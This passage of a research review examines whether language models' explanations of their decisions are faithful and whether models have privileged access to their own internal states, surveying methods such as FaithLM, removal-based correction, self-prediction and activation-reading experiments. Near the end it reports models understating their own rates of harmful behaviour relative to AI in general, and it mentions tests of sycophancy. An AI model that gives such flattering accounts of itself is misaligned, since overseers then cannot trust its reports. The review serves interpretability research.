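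*Faithful Serum*, by Alon, Zimerman and Wolf (2026), uses importance estimates without retraining the model. According to *A Removal Based Approach to Improve LLM Faithfulness at Test-Time*, the method first estimates which parts of the input drove the answer, then makes the model attend to those parts while it writes the explanation. The answer stays the same. The method requires access to the model's internals. Its explanations can be no better than the estimates that guide them, so the disagreement between LIME and gradients is a problem here too.

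### Contradicting the explanation

Chuang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *FaithLM*, avoid importance estimates altogether. They hold that if an explanation is faithful, contradicting it should change the model's prediction. An earlier version of *FaithLM* from 2024 gives the example of a model that is asked whether the positive poles of two magnets can pull each other closer. It answers no, and the explanation is that similar poles push each other away. The researchers then ask again, after a statement that similar poles pull each other closer. The model now answers yes, so the explanation counts as faithful. In general,

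score = model's output for the question − its output for the question with the contradicted explanation

A second language model writes the explanation and rewrites it based on its score, stopping after 20 rounds or when the first model's answer changes. The 2024 version used GPT-3.5 and Claude 2 to explain the answers of two small models, Vicuna-7B and Phi-2. On questions about common sense, reading comprehension and cause and effect, the explanations scored well above those written in one attempt. They also came to resemble explanations that people had written.

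The method is simple and needs no access to the model's internals, but the score may measure how easily a statement can sway the model. Telling a model that similar poles attract practically gives it the new answer, so it would probably say yes whether its original answer came from knowledge of magnetism or from having seen the same question before. A model might also have judged a patient free of heart disease because of his age, yet change its answer on reading that a flat ST segment is a sure sign of disease. An explanation that cited the ST segment would get a high score even though the decision rested on age. Twenty rounds of revision favour whichever statement has the most persuasive opposite. The explanations' resemblance to human ones is evidence of plausibility, so it does not settle whether they reflect the model's reasoning.

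### Making the decision fit the explanation

The removal method, from September 2026, leaves the first explanation as it is and changes the decision:

1. The model answers a question and explains its answer.
2. A helper model lists the concepts in the question and identifies those the explanation does not credit.
3. The helper deletes the uncredited concepts, and the model answers the shortened question in a new conversation.

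In the nursing example, where GPT-3.5 favoured women but never cited gender, the helper would delete the applicants' genders, so the model's second answer could no longer depend on them. If the helper makes no mistakes and the model cites the same concepts both times, no concept it fails to cite can affect the final answer.

*A Removal Based Approach to Improve LLM Faithfulness at Test-Time* reports tests on factual questions with a planted hint and on questions about social stereotypes. The table shows causal concept faithfulness, which is the correlation between how much concepts affect the model's answers and how often its explanations cite them as influences. The middle column shows results with a prompt that told the model to ignore the user's opinion on the hint questions, or to cite exactly the factors that influenced it on the stereotype questions.

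| Questions and model | Untreated | Prompt only | Removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hints, Qwen3.5 9B | 0.274 | 0.475 | 0.873 |
| Hints, Gemma 4 12B | 0.335 | 0.574 | 0.924 |
| Stereotypes, Qwen3.5 9B | 0.780 | 0.807 | 0.786 |
| Stereotypes, Qwen3.5 27B | 0.733 | 0.740 | 0.803 |
| Stereotypes, Gemma 4 12B | 0.622 | 0.663 | 0.819 |

The gains on the hints are large, but they come from an easy case. The researchers used questions where the hint had changed the answer, and each question contained only two concepts, the factual question and the hint. Deleting an unmentioned hint brings both its effect and its citation rate to zero, which scores well on the measure.

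On the stereotype questions, the intervals around the scores overlap heavily. The smaller Qwen model hardly improved because it cited different concepts each time it answered the same question, so the helper deleted different things. Removal also does not address reasons that a model cites but did not use. Combining removal with a prompt that splits a question into parts, each answered in a separate conversation, raised the two Qwen models' scores to 0.890 and 0.843.

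Removing information is suitable for factors that should not affect a decision, such as an applicant's gender. It is riskier when an explanation leaves out something important. If a model's explanation of a diagnosis omits the patient's age, the helper will delete the age, and the model will make a new diagnosis without it. The final explanation may then be more faithful, but the diagnosis may be worse. The method also cannot explain a decision that someone has already acted on, because it produces a new decision.

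### Facts about behaviour or insight into it

These gains do not necessarily mean that the models have learned anything about how they decide. While learning to choose small condos for Macbeth, a model might separately have learned that Macbeth likes small condos, and it might repeat this when asked. Plunkett and colleagues did not test whether the models introspect, and they acknowledge that training on choices may have taught the models to report accurately as a side effect.

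Under the account of parallel explainers given earlier, such a report could still be informative, because the same examples shaped both the choices and the report. But it would be less dependable than a report based on the decision process. If later training changed how the model chose condos, the stored fact might stay the same and become false. Researchers could test this by changing a trained model's preferences without further training, for instance by editing its activations, and checking whether its reports change too.

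The evidence from Zeng and colleagues favours the sceptic, since a model with no access to Llama's workings could learn to predict Llama better than Llama predicted itself. In the *Self-Interpretability* experiments, models improved even on characters that no training examples covered, which is some evidence against the view that they only memorise facts about particular preferences. They could still have improved by learning general lessons about the scale or about what people usually want. Other researchers have fine-tuned models to describe features inside their own networks, which tests for insight more directly.

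The source of a model's explanation matters more for some uses than others. Someone who wants to know whether a different blood pressure would change the model's diagnosis only needs a correct prediction, whatever it is based on. But finding an unknown flaw requires information about the specific model, because general knowledge of how models behave will not reveal flaws peculiar to it.

### Computations with several steps

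Weights and predicted effects are also simpler than most reasoning. In *LLMs struggle to verbalize their internal reasoning* (2026), Emil Ryd describes experiments in which two models, Llama 3.1 8B and gpt-oss-20b, were trained to do tasks by writing only the answer and then asked for explanations.

One task used two tables, one matching Greek letters to numbers and the other matching numbers to colours. Given two letters, the model had to look up their numbers, subtract the smaller from the larger, and name the colour for the result. If alpha is 9 and beta is 4, the answer is the colour for 5. The instructions never mentioned subtraction, and the tables changed every time, so a model that got the answers right had almost certainly calculated the difference. The other tasks were sorting numbers, solving chess puzzles, and playing an invented game on a 4×4 grid, in which a piece can capture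 only from certain squares.

The models improved at all four tasks but could explain only sorting, and not reliably. They made up rules for the grid game. Even their correct explanations of sorting may have been guesses, since increasing order is the obvious rule. When the researchers replaced subtraction with addition in the table task, the model often stated the rule correctly, but it had done so about as often before any training.

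Letting the models reason in words before each move did not solve the problem. When the researchers also trained both models this way on the grid game by reinforcement learning, the models learned to play well, but their written reasoning was incoherent, and gpt-oss-20b continued to write that it did not know the rules.

These experiments have clear limits. Both models are fairly small, and they learned the tasks so narrowly that they often did worse on slight variations. Long training on chess also damaged their general ability to discuss chess, so a bad explanation might result from that damage rather than a lack of access to their reasoning. Most importantly, the researchers trained the models to do the tasks but not to explain them. GPT-4o's stated weights were also only moderately accurate before it was trained on reports.

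Training a model to explain its chess moves would be harder. Plunkett and colleagues could compare a reported weight with a known one, and Zeng and colleagues could run an edited prompt to see what happened, but no such check exists for the steps by which a model finds a move. Ryd proposes rewarding explanations that a second model judges to be sensible and accurate about the position on the board, then testing whether the skill carries over to tasks where the model's reasoning is known. The judge could confirm that a bishop threatens the queen, but not that the threat influenced the model's choice of move.

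## Whether a model knows more about itself than an observer does

A model has privileged access if it has information about itself that an observer of its inputs and outputs lacks. A model without such access can still describe itself accurately by reasoning as a well-informed outsider would.

The term "privileged access" comes from the philosophy of mind. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Self-Knowledge*, most philosophers accept that people can know their own mental states in a way that nobody else can. *In-Context Neurofeedback* (2026) gives the example of hunger, which you can notice without watching your own behaviour. In the heart patient's case, a model with privileged access could tell a doctor something about its diagnosis that a second model, shown the same profile and answer, could not work out.

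Privileged access is different from accuracy. A chatbot that predicts it will refuse to help build a bomb is probably right, but anyone else could make the same prediction. A model could also have inside information and report it inaccurately. Privileged access doesn't imply consciousness either. A program that reads a temperature sensor inside its own computer has information that its users lack, whether or not it feels anything.

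Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) argue in *Can LLMs Introspect?* that introspection in the strong sense also requires second-order computation, in which a model represents something about its own representations, such as that it guessed an answer. They compare this to a feature of some programming languages that lets a program obtain descriptions of the values in its memory and act on those descriptions, as well as use the values themselves. A simple rule that printed a warning whenever a network's activations grew unusually large would not be monitoring the network's states in this sense, even though the warnings would be accurate and would depend on information from inside the network.

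### Predicting yourself and predicting another model

The standard test compares a model with an equally informed outsider. Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024), in *Looking Inward*, trained one model to predict its own behaviour in imagined situations, and trained a second model on records of the first model's behaviour. A question might ask for the third letter of the response that the first model would give to a certain prompt. If A is the first model and B the second,

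self-advantage = accuracy of A predicting A − accuracy of B predicting A

When model A predicts its own behaviour better than model B does, this suggests that A is using information B lacks, provided B is at least as capable and has seen as much of A's behaviour. A 70-billion-parameter Llama model predicted its own behaviour correctly 48.5 percent of the time, while GPT-4o predicted Llama's behaviour correctly 31.8 percent of the time.

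Binder and colleagues also trained a model further to change its behaviour, without giving it any new training in predictions about itself. Its predictions still shifted toward the new behaviour. This counts against the view that the model had only memorised facts about itself, which the experiments with Macbeth's condos could not rule out.

The advantage was limited to simple tasks. The models could not predict properties of long outputs. On a test of sycophancy, or giving in to the user, the models predicted their own behavior no more accurately than another model did (74.5 against 76.5 percent).

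One possible mechanism is self-simulation, in which the model works out what it would answer and then reads off the third letter. In an online discussion of the results, *LLMs can learn about themselves by introspection*, a sceptic suggested that the trained models had merely learned to treat a question about their response as a question about the answer to the prompt. The reply was that a model shows at least minimal introspection if it consistently answers such questions correctly, even where its behaviour differs from other models'. The two sides seem to disagree more about the word "introspection" than about the mechanism. Singh and colleagues hold that self-simulation would meet the condition of privileged access but not that of second-order computation.

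A model could use self-simulation to help explain a diagnosis, for example by considering the same patient at a different age and seeing what it would answer. But models don't necessarily do this when asked to explain themselves. When Mayne, Kearns and colleagues asked models for the smallest edit that would change an answer, the models did not seem to try to predict their own answers.

A self-advantage may also reflect similarity. *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* (2025) warns that it could come from inherent differences between the two models rather than from introspection. Models predict similar models better than dissimilar ones, and a model is most similar to itself. According to *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026), the researchers who raised this objection found no self-advantage beyond what similarity would produce.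 The same paper treats a model's use of its own learned abstractions as privileged access, but not as evidence that the model is aware of how it processes anything.

If the similarity account is right, a near-copy of a model should predict the model about as well as the model predicts itself. General ability can also outweigh any advantage a model has in predicting itself. For example, Zeng and colleagues found that Qwen predicted Llama better than Llama predicted itself.

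### Swapping explanations between models

Mayne and colleagues applied the same idea to explanations. They replaced each model's explanation with one written by a model from another family that had given the same answer to the same question, and compared how much each helped predictors from outside both families. The table shows the average normalised simulatability gain (NSG) for the top three models in each family, with the difference in percentage points. Some differences don't exactly match the other columns because of rounding.

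| Family | Own explanations | Other models' explanations | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 | 34.2% | 31.2% | 3.0 |
| Gemma 3 | 35.0% | 33.2% | 1.7 |
| GPT-5 | 35.9% | 31.7% | 4.3 |
| Claude 4.5 | 30.2% | 28.0% | 2.3 |
| Gemini 3 | 32.9% | 30.2% | 2.7 |

Models' own explanations were more useful in every family, and none of the 95 percent confidence intervals for the difference includes zero. Some of the advantage may come from reasoning that a model wrote before answering and that other models never saw. The Gemma models, which do not reason this way, still had an advantage, though it was the smallest of the five families.

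The differences are small in practice. Without explanations, predictors were right about 72 percent of the time, which left 28 points to gain. An NSG difference of 1.7 to 4.3 points therefore means only about 0.5 to 1.2 more correct predictions per hundred. Other models' explanations gave 88 to 95 percent of the benefit of a model's own.

The difference between a model's own explanations and other models' explanations doesn't show that models know little about themselves. The other models were explaining their own answers, so the difference depends partly on how similarly the models decide. In the toy case with the age and cholesterol rules, suppose that every model names its own rule correctly 80 percent of the time, and that two models share a rule 95 percent of the time. On patients where the rules disagree, a predictor who follows a model's own explanation is right 80 percent of the time,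 and one who follows the other model's explanation is right 77 percent of the time (0.95 × 0.8 + 0.05 × 0.2). Guessing gives 50 percent, so NSG is 60 percent with the model's own explanation and 54 percent with the other's. The other model's explanation provides nine tenths of the benefit, even though each model describes only its own rule.

The result does not prove self-knowledge either, because a model's general opinions about heart disease probably influence both its diagnoses and its explanations. Its explanations would then fit its later diagnoses better than another model's explanations would, even if it had no information about how it reached its first diagnosis.

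Mayne and colleagues conclude that self-explanations contain information that cannot be derived from a model's inputs and outputs. Their test does not establish this, because the other models explained a single answer they happened to share with the target and had not studied its behaviour. The self-explanations had only a small advantage over the other models' explanations, and it might disappear if the outsider had read hundreds of the target's diagnoses.

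### Reading activations in a familiar format

Li, Guo and colleagues (*Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, 2026) tested whether models can learn to describe their own internal workings. They took features that a sparse autoencoder had found in Llama 3.1 8B, such as one that might be active on the names of cities. They then trained several models to describe what activates a feature when given that feature in place of a word. The explainer models were trained copies, while the target model, Llama 3.1 8B, stayed fixed.

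Both columns give scores out of 100. The first shows how closely the descriptions of new features matched existing labels, as judged by another model. The second shows how well descriptions of full activations, which the explainers had not seen in training, predicted where in a text similar activations would occur.

| Explainer | Features | Full activations |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B (same as the target) | 76.2 | 49.7 |
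| Llama 3 8B | 77.0 | 49.3 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, instruction-tuned | 77.1 | 46.9 |
| Qwen3 8B | 70.3 | 21.1 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 63.9 | 12.6 |
| Llama 3.1 70B, after aligning activations | 74.1 | 33.8 |
| Label of the most similar training feature | 58.5 | 38.9 |

Llama described its own features better than Qwen described them, and the gap was much larger on full activations. Llama also learned faster, reaching 71 percent of its final score on features with 0.8 percent of the training features, while Qwen reached 35 percent of its own, lower final score. Li, Guo and colleagues take these results as evidence of privileged access.

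A simpler explanation is that Llama can read Llama's activations more easily because they are in its own format, which another model could learn. Two results in the table support this. Llama 3 8B, a different but closely related model, described the target as well as the target's own copy did. The 70-billion-weight model also improved greatly when the researchers first trained a layer to convert the target's activations into something like its own. They report no such preliminary training for Qwen, so some of Qwen's deficit may come from having to learn the conversion during the main training.

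Li, Guo and colleagues suggest that similarity between two models' activations predicts how well one can explain the other. Their results show that a copy of the target is a convenient and efficient explainer. But a closely related model did just as well, so this practical advantage does not depend on the explainer being the same model as the target.

The format objection does not apply to another of their tests, in which the explainers read only text. The researchers added hints such as "Hint: A" to multiple-choice questions and trained explainers to predict whether and how Qwen3 8B's answer would change without the hint. A trained copy of Qwen was exactly right 83.4 percent of the time, compared with 58.1 percent for a trained Llama and 8.9 percent for an untrained Qwen. This large self-advantage could come from self-simulation, because a copy of Qwen can work out what Qwen would answer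 without the hint by answering the question itself.

### When outsiders do as well

Comşa and Shanahan count any accurate report of an internal state as introspection if the state helped to cause the report. In response, Song, Lederman and colleagues (2025) propose a stricter definition in *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI*. A model introspects only if it learns about its internal states by a process more reliable than any that a third party could use without using more computation. They give the example of an experimenter who takes a sleeping person's temperature. If the person wakes, reads the thermometer and correctly reports a fever, the fever caused the report, but the person has not introspected.

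Their experiments concern a different temperature, the setting that controls how randomly a language model picks its next word. They had four GPT and Gemini models write a sentence about elephants, unicorns or murlocs (creatures from a video game) and then say whether their temperature was high or low. The models nearly always answered high when asked for a "crazy" sentence and low when asked for a factual one, whatever the real setting. They were no better at judging their own temperature than at judging another model's from its sentence, and did no better than chance at either.

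This shows that a confident self-report can be based entirely on evidence that anyone could read. But a model is unlikely to have privileged access to its temperature. The setting takes effect after the network has computed how likely each next word is, so the network can detect it only through the words already chosen. The reasons for a diagnosis, by contrast, affect what the network computes.

Singh and colleagues re-examined experiments in which models seemed to read their own activations. In one, researchers gave a model a false statement, such as that the capital of France is Rome, and measured how strongly its activations favoured either its own knowledge or the statement. They sorted the results into three groups, showed the model some examples, and asked it to predict the group for new cases. Singh and colleagues trained simple classifiers on the same task, using only the initial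 numerical codes for two names, such as "France" and "Rome".

| Measurement to predict | Llama 3 70B | Classifier | Gemma 3 27B | Classifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strength of the model's own knowledge | 0.46 | 0.50 | 0.48 | 0.57 |
| Strength of the false statement | 0.54 | 0.55 | 0.42 | 0.50 |

The figures are accuracies. The classifiers did at least as well as the models without access to the models' later computations, so the models' success is not evidence that they used their own activations, though they may have. Similarly, text-only baselines matched some activation verbalizers, which are explainers outside the model, so the success of those verbalizers is not evidence that they used the activations.

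A second experiment tests models on something the text alone cannot reveal. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, researchers added the activation pattern for a concept to a Claude model's activations, and Claude sometimes reported that something had been injected. Singh and colleagues repeated this on open models and added a condition in which the prompt told the model that it was obsessed with a concept, but its activations were not altered. Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen3 32B, which could often detect real injections, frequently reported an injection here too. Even when they could choose "the prompt was manipulated" as an answer, they could not reliably tell the two conditions apart. They seem to have detected something unusual without recognizing whether their activations had been altered.

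Whether a model's access to its own states counts as privileged also depends on what the observer can see. In *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection*, Rubin, Timmel and colleagues (2026) disturbed the activations for one of nine sentences and asked OLMo 3 32B which sentence it was. In its best setting, the model was right 89.6 percent of the time, while someone who saw only the text would have had to guess, with an 11.1 percent chance of being right. But a simple classifier trained on labelled activations was right 99.1 percent of the time. When they disturbed a later layer with the same relative strength, the model's accuracy fell to 37.7 percent. So the model had an advantage over observers who could see only its text, but not over those who could inspect its activations.

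The broadest negative result is about models' predictions of their own behaviour. *Strangers to Themselves* (Blandfort and Pawar, 2026) measured how often 12 models (counting versions with and without reasoning separately) did things such as abandon a correct answer under pressure. It then tested how well different sources predicted which situations would produce more of each behaviour. In the first three rows of the table, the models had seen the exact test questions.

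| Source of the prediction | Correlation with the model's behaviour |
|---|---|
| The model, asked about itself | 0.24 |
| The model, asked about capable AI agents in general | 0.28 |
| Average of other models' answers about themselves | 0.35 |
| Average measured behaviour of other models | 0.53 |

Asking a model about itself was no better for predicting its behaviour than asking it about AI in general. The third row overstates the outsiders' advantage, because averaging many answers removes noise. In a fairer comparison, each model's answers matched its own behaviour better than other models' behaviour by only 0.02. The models often had distinctive behaviour to know about, since on tests of whether AI agents follow policies, up to 97 percent of the reliably measurable variation was specific to the individual model.

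These predictions concern behaviour in general, not the reasons for a decision the model has just made. The models had no special training, whereas Binder's positive results came from specially trained models on simple tasks. The findings are therefore compatible, but they give little reason to assume that an ordinary chatbot has privileged access. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* similarly concludes that privileged access is possible for certain tasks under favourable conditions, but not universal or reliable.

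### Does a useful explanation need privileged access?

Song and colleagues argue that if a third party could give the same report by the same method, asking the model is no different in practice from using an external evaluator. The NSG results strengthen this argument. Other models' explanations of their own answers achieved an NSG of 28.0 to 33.2 percent, so most of the gain is available without an explanation from the model under study. A high NSG is therefore weak evidence that a model is reporting its own reasons. On this view, the relevant figure is the remaining 1.7 to 4.3 points.

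In the same results, however, explanations written by models with no access to the target removed about 30 percent of predictors' errors. An explanation can therefore help someone predict a model's answers without privileged access.

Training results also show no sign of privileged access. In *Would this change your answer?*, models learned to predict how edits to a prompt would change their behaviour, and the skill carried over to planted hints that they had not trained on. But on natural behaviours, models trained on another model's results did as well as models trained on their own.

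Identifying a model's peculiarities requires information about that model, but an outsider can often get it from the model's record. When Blandfort and Pawar gave a model its own measured history, its predictions correlated with its behaviour at 0.19, while Claude Sonnet 4's predictions of that model from the same history reached 0.28.

An outsider can also run experiments. *Would this change your answer?* describes an AI investigator that edits prompts and reruns a model to find the causes of odd behaviour, at about one to two dollars per case. One model had turned a light-hearted comedy into a story of psychological decline. The phrase "I'm hooked on being accepted" in the prompt caused the shift, and the story remained a comedy when the investigator changed "I'm hooked on" to "I love". The investigator didn't need general knowledge of chatbots or the model's own account to confirm this.

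This weakens the case for requiring privileged access, but outside investigation has limits. Someone has to think of the right edit, and a model with inside information could suggest one that nobody else would. The model also has to remain available. Song and colleagues could not repeat Comşa and Shanahan's experiment on the original Gemini models because Google no longer offered them. If a hospital's supplier withdraws a model, the explanation recorded with a diagnosis may be the only evidence of how the model reached it.

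Even then, inside information helps only if the model reports it candidly. The models that Blandfort and Pawar tested estimated their own rates of harmful behaviour to be about 15 percentage points lower than those of AI agents in general. Asking a model about its own bias or misconduct may therefore give a less accurate answer than asking it about AI in general or asking another model.
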